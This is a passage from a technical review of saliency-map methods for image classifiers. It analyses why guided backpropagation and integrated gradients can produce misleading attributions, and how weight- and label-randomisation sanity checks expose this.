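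Even in theory, guided backpropagation copies the image only approximately. It recovers every patch at the same length, so dark and bright patches contribute equally. Nie and colleagues derive the image from these patches by assuming that all the original patches have the same length and by ignoring the borders.

The number of filters needed depends on their size. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A neuron in a fully connected layer takes the entire image as input, so its weight vector has as many entries as the image, and averaging out the sideways components requires far more neurons. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable image of a cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden neurons produced noise. Even on a picture shrunk to 64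 × 64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected neurons did worse than 64 convolutional filters.

Max-pooling does not change the guided map, but it does change the deconvnet's, because the deconvnet does not exclude neurons that were inactive in the forward pass. Without pooling, the deconvnet therefore includes both filters that respond positively to the patch and filters that respond negatively, and these average to zero. A pooling layer sends the signal back only to the largest value in each neighbourhood, which is usually positive, so pooling has approximately the same effect as excluding inactive neurons. This explains why Springenberg and colleagues found that the deconvnet failed without switches while guided backpropagation did not need them.

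For deeper random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the first hidden layer is still approximately random with mean zero, so the same calculation applies. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) object in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that after one guided step the signal already resembles the activations of the layer it has reached. The two are then no longer independent, so the mean of their product is no longer the product of their means. They prove instead that if a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, a signal aligned with the layer's activations produces a map at least as similar to the layer's input as a random signal does. In practice, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph even through a deep random network, VGG-16.

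### What training changes

Trained weights are neither independent nor normally distributed, so Nie and colleagues' theorem does not apply to them. Zheng and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with a weaker condition, that the weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. In a test on VGG-16, guided backpropagation reproduced the image as well with weights drawn from a ring, which meet this condition, as with normally distributed weights. It did clearly worse with weights drawn uniformly from a square, which do not meet it. But training breaks the weaker condition too. The trained VGG-16's weight vectors were more alike in direction and more varied in length than random ones, and its guided maps resembled the image less.

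Part of the argument still holds. Leaving aside the constants b, any first-layer neuron that a patch activates has weights within 90° of that patch, whether or not the network is trained. The guided map adds up these weights with multipliers that are never negative, so its result for the patch also stays within 90° of the patch, for any class. The plain gradient can also subtract weights, so it can point in any direction. This restriction on the guided map rules out only half of the possible directions, so it does not make the map a copy of the image.

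Nie and colleagues describe the guided map of a trained network as a partial recovery of the input image. Trained filters respond to only some patterns, such as edges in the first layer, and the network drops patches that activate none of them. The map shows what is left, which looks much like the output of an edge detector with some of the background missing.

They tested this by giving VGG-16 its trained weights only up to a certain layer and random weights above it. As the trained part grew from the first convolutional block to the fifth, the guided map lost more and more of the background. Adding the trained fully connected layers changed almost nothing. They also randomised one layer at a time in the trained network. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomising one in the third block left much of the background. Randomising a layer in the fifth block left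 the map clean, with the background gone. These comparisons were made by eye on a few images, but they agree with the theory. Guided maps do depend on training, mainly through the convolutional filters, especially the early ones. Networks trained on photographs usually learn similar edge filters in their first layer, so their guided maps are likely to be similar even if they reach their decisions differently.

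### Weak dependence on the class

In a trained network, the weights of different classes no longer come from one distribution, so the small effect of the class needs another explanation. Nie and colleagues argue that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every neuron in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, and that every class gets this map too, since its own map can only be a sum of copies.

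The last step of the argument is sound. Suppose one neuron sends back (10, 1) and another sends back (10, −1). A class that relies on only one of them gets that neuron's vector, and a class that relies on both gets something in between. The difference would stand out only if one vector were subtracted from the other, giving (0, 2), and the guided rule never subtracts at a ReLU. The evidence for the shared map is weaker. Nie and colleagues found that the histograms of two neurons' weights were very similar, but a histogram doesn't show which weight belongs to which input, so two quite different neurons can have the same histogram.

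More direct measurements support the conclusion. For 10,000 ImageNet pictures, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation, in both a random and a trained VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient changed a lot and the guided map hardly at all. Neither result shows that the gradient's changes are informative, since two noisy maps are always far apart. But a map that barely changes when the classification switches from "panda" to "busby" can't explain why the network classified the picture as one rather than the other.

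Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, measured how similar a method's maps are for different classes, using a measure from Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*. For each image, they compared VGG-16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes using the rank correlation of their edge directions. The average was 0.99 for guided backpropagation and 0.44 for the plain gradient. The two methods differ only in whether negative signals pass, so the rule must account for the gap. RectGrad, a similar method that passes only large positive contributions, also scored 0.99, but fell to 0.72 when they let large negative contributions through as well.

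Khakzar and colleagues then used photographs containing several kinds of object, and checked whether the brightest point of each class's map fell on an object of that class. Guided backpropagation succeeded 48.7% of the time, and 47.5% when they replaced every map with the one for the top-scoring class, so using the correct class's map made almost no difference. The same replacement lowered the plain gradient's success rate from 52.7% to 45.1%. That drop is not large either, and they noticed that for many images the plain gradients of different classes also looked alike.

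### How later layers lose their influence

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) studied the same question for a wider group of methods that modify backpropagation. Their theorem is about the z⁺ rule, which some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation use. Under this rule, each neuron divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices.

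Multiplying by a non-negative matrix pulls signals together. For example, let every layer have the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and start with (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another:

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Cosine of the angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

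The columns of the product span a cone, and each further matrix can only produce vectors inside it, so the cone narrows. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, provided that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-one matrix has the form cγᵀ and turns any signal v into (γ · v)c, so v affects only the size and sign of the result. The last layers of the network determine v. Once the product of the earlier layers is close to rank one, the last layers can therefore change only the scale or sign of the map, not its pattern. Real networks have finitely many layers, but in a simulation with matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the signals became indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision after seven steps. Convolutions slow the convergence because distant parts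 of the image mix only gradually.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation. The matrices in guided backpropagation contain the network's own weights, including negative ones, and blocking negative signals makes its backward pass nonlinear, so the pass is not a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues state that guided backpropagation fails for a different reason and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Their own contribution on the method is a set of measurements on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

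In one test they fed two random signals into a late layer, sent both back by the guided rule, and computed the cosine similarity between them as they moved toward the input. The median reached at least 0.99, as it did for every method they tested except DeepLIFT and a version of relevance propagation equivalent to gradient times input. They computed the similarity separately at each position in the image, so this result alone would still allow later layers to make some regions brighter than others. A second test compared the whole map for the correct class with the whole map for a random class. SSIM was close to 1 for the methods whose signals had converged, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Replacing the weights of late layers with random ones divided the methods into the same two groups. The tests described later examine this in more detail.

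Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it averages ordinary gradients, whose negative entries keep the signals from converging. DeepLIFT also prevents convergence, by letting positive and negative scores influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction from DeepLIFT, its signals converged like those of the other methods.

Guided maps still depend somewhat on the later layers. Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 to zero, keeping for instance only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and the guided map lost much of its content. Replacing the weights with random ones did far less damage. They explain that random weights still leave many active neurons on the same side as the layer's input, whereas the deletion leaves too few. The later layers therefore have to pass on a broad enough signal, but it matters little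 which neurons carry it. Starting the backward pass in a high layer from only the weakest tenth of the active neurons gave almost the same result as starting from the strongest tenth.

### Can the original purpose justify the rule?

Springenberg and colleagues designed the rule to show what excites a neuron, so a defender can say that using it to explain classifications is a misuse. Sarpong and Commey likewise trace attribution failures in general to using a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer.

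The defence works well for early layers. For a neuron in the first layer, the guided map is the neuron's filter, which is also its gradient. The defence is less convincing for higher layers, even if one only wants to know what excites a neuron. A pixel can excite a neuron by switching off another neuron that inhibits it, as x does in f, and the guided map then misses that pixel. A pixel can also receive a high score without affecting the neuron at all, like x₂ in the cancelling pair. And if most neurons in a high layer get nearly the same map, the map does not show what distinguishes them. *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) studied a closely related combination of the deconvnet and the gradient, and described its answer to whether such methods are useful for visualising neurons as "partially negative".

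A network labels a picture "cat" because the logit for cat is higher than the one for dog, so a map that explains this decision must change when it is computed for dog instead. Guided backpropagation's maps mostly stay the same, and they also leave out evidence against a class. Even so, people began using the method to explain decisions early on. Grün and colleagues, for example, described guided maps as showing the features important for the classification.

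Zheng and colleagues defend a more modest reading, in which the map shows what information the network took from the image, not a score for each pixel. They rescaled guided maps to look like ordinary images and fed them back into a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. The network's original prediction was more often correct for images where the evidence for the predicted class stayed about the same than for images where it changed sharply. This suggests that the maps preserve something the network can use and may help flag doubtful predictions. It does not show that they explain a particular class, because a map that preserves the outline of a clearly visible cat would pass this test even if the map for "dog" were identical.

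Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness may not matter much in some applications, such as diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Local, low-level features of the scan predict the diagnosis, and there is little conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain. A guided map could then mark the relevant tissue reasonably well, but a doctor could not tell from it whether a given region counted for or against the diagnosis in the network's output.

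## What follows from the formula of integrated gradients

Guided backpropagation goes wrong because it changes the backward pass at each ReLU. Integrated gradients does not change the backward pass, so its problems come from two other parts of the formula, the baseline and the line of images between the baseline and the picture.

### The factor (pixel minus baseline)

Because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′, a pixel that equals the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the network responds to it. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (1 − x₂), where a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel both raise the output. At the image (1, 0) the output is 2, and the attributions depend on the baseline:

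| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Opposite of the image (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |

Switching from a black baseline to a white one reverses which pixel appears to matter. Every row satisfies completeness, so checking the sum doesn't help in choosing a baseline.

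Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed the same effect in photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. With a baseline of another colour, the pixels of that colour disappeared instead. They also give a medical example, in which a network has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's reading is 0. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no attribution, although that reading would be fatal.

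Dropping the factor is not a simple fix, because the attributions would then no longer add up to the change in output.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the baseline to carry no signal, and they warned that a class score near zero does not guarantee this. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope can make its score for "elephant" zero, but a map computed from that baseline may show traces of the change. They considered random noise as legitimate a baseline as a black image. One advantage they saw in the black image was that its maps may show edges more cleanly, which concerns the maps' appearance rather than their faithfulness.

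### How much the choice matters

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect on 500 ImageNet pictures with the network ResNet18. Their score, DiffID, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They compared the straight line with two other paths, which a later part of this section explains:

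| Path | Black baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The blurred baseline nearly doubled the score of integrated gradients and removed most of the difference between paths. From a black baseline, the spectral path scored more than twice as high as the straight line, but from a blurred copy it was only 0.01 ahead. Papers that compare paths only from a black baseline may therefore attribute to the path an improvement that a better baseline would also have given.

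The score also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that any choice of replacement favours some attribution methods over others. Each replacement it tested either left information in the image or produced images too unlike real ones. Sturmfels and colleagues saw a possible case of this bias in their tests on 1,000 pictures, where the blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the map, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random map. The figures for ResNet18 show that the baseline matters, but not which one is most faithful.

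The ranking of baselines also varies between networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant that reweights the path for stability. Single-colour baselines scored close to black, with four measures staying within 0.7% of their average for the network EVA-02 and within 4% for ResNet101. Random noise reduced the overlap between map and object by 31% for EVA-02 but gave the best overlap of any baseline for ResNet101. The choice of colour mattered more for plain integrated gradients, whose score in the ResNet18 test rose from 0.156 to 0.272 when average colour replaced black.

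### The baseline as part of the question

Defenders reply that needing a baseline is not a defect, because choosing one defines the question. Sarpong and Commey phrase that question as "Compared to what?", and Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, compare attribution without a baseline to measuring a car's speed without a reference object, which has no meaning. On this view, both maps of the two-pixel image are right. Only the first pixel differs from a black image, so it accounts for the whole rise in output when the baseline is black, while only the second differs from a white image.

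I find no error in this argument, but it helps only when the user knows which comparison they want.

The obvious baseline for blood sugar is a healthy reading. Photographs have no pixel value that means "nothing here", since black is also a colour that objects have. A map of the whale computed with a black baseline therefore does not show which parts of the animal mattered.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline, rather than to the class score itself. Cui and Fan recommend a black baseline, even though an object detector they tested still produced bounding boxes and class scores for black images. Two networks can give different outputs for the same black image, so their attributions may add up to different totals even when both give the photograph the same class score. Anyone comparing networks should at least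 use the same baseline for all of them, because randomly drawn baselines would add more variation.

### What happens along the path

The images between the baseline and the photograph are ones the network never saw in training. They are darker versions of the photograph if the baseline is black, and blends of two photographs if the baseline is another photograph. The network's responses to these images contribute to the map, even if those responses are odd. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that tests that remove pixels have the same weakness. Altered images are hard to avoid, because the gradient at the original image alone misses pixels whose effect has levelled off.

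Levelling off, or saturation, causes a second problem. On the way from black, the class score often rises quickly and then hardly changes for the rest of the path. By completeness, the attributions from the flat stretch must sum to about zero, but individual ones can still be large. For example, let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 5 ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) − 5 ReLU(x₃ − 0.5)

at the image (2, 1, 1) with a black baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and stays at 1 in the second. The first pixel causes the entire rise and gets an attribution of 1. In the second half, the other two pixels gain 2.5 and −2.5, which cancel in the output but dominate the map.

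*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani et al., 2020) measured how common this is by splitting the integral at the point where the output levels off. Across several network designs, the attributions from the saturated part were often larger in total size than those from the rising part, although the individual gradients were smaller. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes the saturated gradients as low quality and gives an example where the gradient at α = 0.02 alone produces a better-looking map than the full integral.

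Whether these attributions are noise depends on what the map is meant to explain. In the three-pixel example, turning only the second pixel black would lower the output from 1 to −1.5, so its large attribution reflects a real dependence. Miglani and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the integral before saturation, which gives (1, 0, 0) and misses that dependence. On a straight path, this shortened integral equals the integrated gradients map of the darker photograph at the point where the path was cut. It explains how the network first reached its score along the path, but not everything the score depends on in the original photograph.

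Integrated gradients can also miss a dependence when the path crosses only flat regions. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) is zero along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both attributions are 0, even though turning the second pixel black would raise the output from 0 to 0.5. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection for language models in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*: a gradient can be zero although a larger change to the input alters the output. They add second derivatives and a test that masks each word. In a ReLU network, masking could help, but second derivatives would not, since they are zero wherever the function is flat.

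Completeness partly answers this objection. An all-zero map is possible only if the output is the same at the image and at the baseline, so a confidently classified image cannot get one when the baseline is a black image that scores near zero. Completeness doesn't rule out a zero attribution for an individual pixel, because the other pixels' attributions can add up to the whole difference.

### Other baselines and other paths

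**Averaging over baselines.** The simplest response to the blind spot is to average the maps from a black and a white baseline, which gives (0.5, 0.5) in the two-pixel example. Expected gradients, by Erion and colleagues, draws many baselines from the training images. Each draw picks a random point on the line between the input and that baseline, so it needs only one gradient. The attributions then sum to the output minus its average over the baselines, but Sturmfels and colleagues found that the sum converges more slowly than with a single baseline. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) report in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background. Averaging also doesn't always remove the blind spot. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, the averaged attribution is wᵢ times the difference between the pixel and its mean over the baselines, so a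 pixel equal to that mean still gets zero.

Using the opposite of the image as the baseline, as in the last row of the two-pixel table, keeps every pixel well away from its baseline value. But the opposite image contains a lot of information about the original, so it does not represent absence.

**Blurring.** A blurred copy removes detail while keeping the overall colours, but pixels similar to their neighbours barely change, so the map favours edges and fine texture. In *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan made the whole path out of blurred copies, starting from a very blurred image and gradually sharpening it. They say this removes the need to choose a baseline, though the user still has to choose the strength of the initial blur. Kim and colleagues found that this method's maps concentrated on object outlines. In their main comparison on ImageNet with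 ResNet18, the method scored 0.312, against 0.159 for integrated gradients from a black baseline. Since a straight path from a blurred copy scored 0.304 in their baseline test, most of the improvement may come from the starting image.

**Guided paths.** *Guided Integrated Gradients* changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to keep the path away from regions where the gradients are large and erratic. The paper's example shows less noise outside the object. But the path depends on the network, so the method is no longer linear, and the map of an average of two networks need not be the average of their maps. Two networks are also harder to compare, because their gradients come from different intermediate images. Since each step depends on the gradients from the last, a graphics processor cannot compute all the steps at once.

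**Spectral paths.** Kim and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. Their path adds the large patterns first, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. The path depends only on the image and the baseline, so the method keeps linearity and implementation invariance. Computing a map took about 16% longer than with a straight line.

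The method's drawback is that pixel values can reverse direction along its path and leave the valid range. Take a two-by-two image with white pixels (value 1) in the top row and at the lower left, and a black pixel (value 0) at the lower right. The largest pattern alone gives the black pixel a value of 0.45 and the upper-left pixel 1.17, and the second pattern corrects both. A pixel that equals the baseline can therefore receive a non-zero attribution, which reduces the blind spot, but that attribution can be negative even where brightening the pixel never lowers the output. Non-decreasing positivity, one of the axioms that single out the straight line, rules this out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument concerns how well the path reconstructs the image, not how faithful the map is. In a small trial on text, the method came close to integrated gradients only when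 they made its path nearly straight.

**Manifold paths.** Other methods are designed to keep every intermediate image realistic. They use a second network, trained to compress images into short codes and reconstruct them, and draw the path through the codes. The map then depends on that network's errors as well as on the classifier. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, two such methods scored 0.150 and 0.160 for ResNet18, little or no better than the straight line's 0.159. Either unrealistic images were not the main problem, or the second network's images were not realistic enough to help.

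### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

A more general criticism applies to any choice of baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from an attribution what would happen if a feature changed a little. Their theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

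The idea of the proof fits in one pixel. Let the pixel's value be 0.8 and the baseline 0, and suppose the user wants to know how the output responds between 0.7 and 0.9. Three functions, all with output 0 at the baseline, behave as follows:

- The first rises steadily, and its output equals the pixel value throughout.
- The second rises to 0.9 by the time the pixel reaches 0.7, then falls to 0.7 as the pixel reaches 0.9.
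- The third rises to 0.8 by the time the pixel reaches 0.7, then stays there.

All three functions have output 0.8 at the image, so by completeness each has the same attribution, 0.8. Near the image, however, one is rising, one is falling and one is flat. The attribution depends only on the function's values at the baseline and the image, and the function can bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the image to produce any attribution. Because integrated gradients is linear, adding up functions of this kind extends the construction to many pixels. ReLU networks can easily represent such functions.

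A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that brightening the pixel would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the pixel has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the second inference, treating entry criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

The theorem covers any rule that uses attributions to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first kind is true and its worst-case chance when the second is true sum to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of models is rich enough to contain such bent functions.

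Training may never produce the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of one-variable functions with a randomly drawn coefficient. They proved that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effects little better than chance in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image experiments tested single pixels and used only 20 steps for integrated gradients, so they are weak evidence about whether a map can find an important region.

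A second reply is that the theorem shows a mismatch between the method and the question. Each of the three one-pixel functions differs from its baseline output by 0.8, and the attribution is correctly 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is enough to answer the user's question when the change is small enough. This defence works if users read attributions only as shares of a difference in output, but many read them as predictions of what a change would do. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation because that method is not complete, which is not an advantage.

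Someone who can specify the task can still test the network directly, despite the theorem. To find out whether a network reacts to a watermark, one can change the watermark's pixels many times and look at the output. Suppose the question is whether changing a pixel by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01, and the output never changes faster than the pixel does. By the formula of Bilodeau and colleagues, five random trials then detect a sensitive network with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and never flag a network that does not react at all. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and for ten pixels they estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials.

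*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different result, about rankings of correlated features. Networks A and B, with logits 2x₁ and 2x₂, illustrate it. A faithful ranking puts the first pixel on top for A and the second for B, so any ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two pixels unranked.

### Adding the same function to every logit

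The choice of output can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function g of the image. Adding g to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, while the predictions and the training loss stay the same.

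For instance, suppose a network with two classes has the logits 2x₁ and 0, and we add 5x₂ to both. At the image (1, 1) with a black baseline, integrated gradients for the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5). The second pixel now dominates the map, although it has no influence on the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) showed this on an image classifier by making all the logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer. This changed the heatmaps of a soccer ball computed from the logits, but not those computed from the probabilities.

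Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks compute different logits and are therefore different functions. One remedy is to explain the probability or the difference between two logits. In the example, the difference gives (2, 0) both before and after the addition. Confident probabilities have near-zero gradients, but this is less of a problem for integrated gradients, which also uses gradients from earlier on the path. Even so, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods that integrate gradients performed better on logits than on probabilities. So a logit can be the better choice for an ordinary network, even though it does not protect against an altered one.

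Ordinary training does not add an arbitrary g on purpose, and logit gradients often mark recognisable objects even though the predictions do not require it. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that this happens because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. If so, a logit gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of its class, which is not the same as what separates that class from others. They tested this by training a network to match its logit gradients more closely to the distribution of real images. The gradient maps became more structured and explanatory, though accuracy on a set of small photographs with 100 classes fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Reducing the match made the maps less structured and explanatory.

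The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. Other parts of training, such as a penalty on large weights, may restrict g, but two training runs could still produce networks with similar predictions and different g. Their logit maps would then differ for a reason unrelated to how either network tells the classes apart. Comparing maps of logit differences as well would help to detect this.

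## Tests that randomise the weights or the labels

A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The weight randomisation test replaces some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. The label randomisation test compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

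### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran their main experiment on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised the weights in 17 stages, from the output layer down towards the image, until no trained weights were left. In separate runs, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. They repeated both procedures on a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, which they trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a black background, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, cut off at the extremes. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

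They compared maps by eye and with four measures: rank correlation with signs, rank correlation without signs, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). HOG records the directions of edges in each part of a picture. They also compared gradient and integrated gradients maps with pure noise to learn how unrelated maps score. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

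When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the plain gradient changed, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse map from the activations of the last convolutional layer. They report that guided backpropagation's maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomised from the top. The maps also stayed almost the same whichever single layer they randomised. They also computed guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray for an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from their bones, and for the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

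For the upper layers, this finding agrees with the theory. For the lowest layers, "no change" is probably too strong, since VGG-16's guided maps changed visibly when Nie and colleagues randomised early layers. Adebayo and colleagues also used some judgement in deciding which methods passed, because they did not set a score that a method had to stay below. On Inception v3, the SSIM of Grad-CAM maps stayed as high as that of guided maps, yet they counted Grad-CAM as passing.

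### Why integrated gradients maps still look like the image

Integrated gradients had mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and SSIM, HOG and the unsigned rank correlation all stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues therefore did not class the method as failing outright, although later papers often say they did.

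The signs change first because the top layers determine whether a feature counts for or against a class. A random output weight is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever the trained weight was. After randomisation, a pixel's attribution is therefore about equally likely to keep or reverse its sign, and the signed correlation averages out to zero. The plain gradient behaves the same way, and on Inception v3 its signed curve matched that of integrated gradients.

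The shape of the image remains visible after randomisation because the formula multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's brightness, which does not depend on the network. For example, suppose an image has eight black pixels and two white ones. The trained network gives the white pixels attributions of 3 and −2, and the random network gives them −2 and 3. Both give the black pixels 0. Shown as absolute values, both maps are two bright dots on a black background. The rank correlation between the maps is −1 with signs but 0.98 without them, even though the larger absolute value is on a different white pixel in each map.

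Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated the effect without a network by multiplying an image by arrays of random numbers. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially for images with a lot of black. The same happens in a linear model with random weights. The model's gradient is its weights, so the gradient map is pure noise. The integrated gradients map is that noise multiplied by the image, and it looks like a grainy copy of the image.

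### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared Inception v3's saliency maps for three photographs with the output of an edge detector, which depends only on the image, and the two looked strikingly similar. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps with the highest SSIM to the edge detector's output, and their maps also changed least under randomisation. When the researchers blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps, the guided maps looked much the same.

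They also showed how edges can appear in the maps of a network that has learned nothing. Their example has one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and an output that sums the results. A one-dimensional version is easier to follow. Let the filter compute 2 × (left neighbour) − (right neighbour) at each position, and let the image be a row of pixels that steps from dark to bright:

| | | | | | | | | |
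|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter response | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the output | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(The row continues with the same brightness on both sides.) In the flat regions every ReLU is active, so every pixel has the same gradient. Around the step, two ReLUs switch off and the gradient changes, so even the plain gradient marks the edge, although the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers.

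A network may rely on outlines, so a map that resembles the output of an edge detector can be correct. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warns of confirmation bias, in which a viewer who sees the outline of a bird in the map takes it as the reason for the label "bird". Only a test that changes the network can show whether the outline came from the network or from the photograph.

### Shuffling the labels

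For the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with shuffled training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps of these networks with those of normally trained ones on the same test images.

The plain gradient maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still showed positive attributions over most of the digit, which a viewer could easily take for a sensible explanation. Many attributions in the integrated gradients maps changed sign, but the digit remained visible.

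The random-label results are harder to interpret than the random-weight results. A network that has memorised arbitrary labels still has to tell individual images of handwritten digits apart, and most of the information for doing so lies in and around the strokes. A correct map of such a network might therefore mark the digit too. The test does show that a clearly outlined digit is not evidence that a network has learned to read digits.

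### Signs, black pixels and the multiplier

Earlier in 2018, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps, both to the eye and by unsigned rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, published the first reply before the full paper appeared. They argued that for integrated gradients the similarity came from the analysis. They claimed only that the experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

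They first point out that about 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so with a black baseline about 80% of the attributions are zero for every network. Rank correlation counts these shared zeros as agreement. In a simulation with two lists of random positive numbers, setting the same half of the positions to zero in both lists was enough to raise the correlation above 0.8.

They then repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST images, using only the pixels that were not black. The unsigned rank correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. To find out why it did not reach zero, they multiplied images by pairs of random arrays and correlated the products, which gave an average of 0.424. So after randomisation, the map was about as similar to the original as two random maps of the same image are to each other. With signs and all pixels included,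 the correlation fell to zero.

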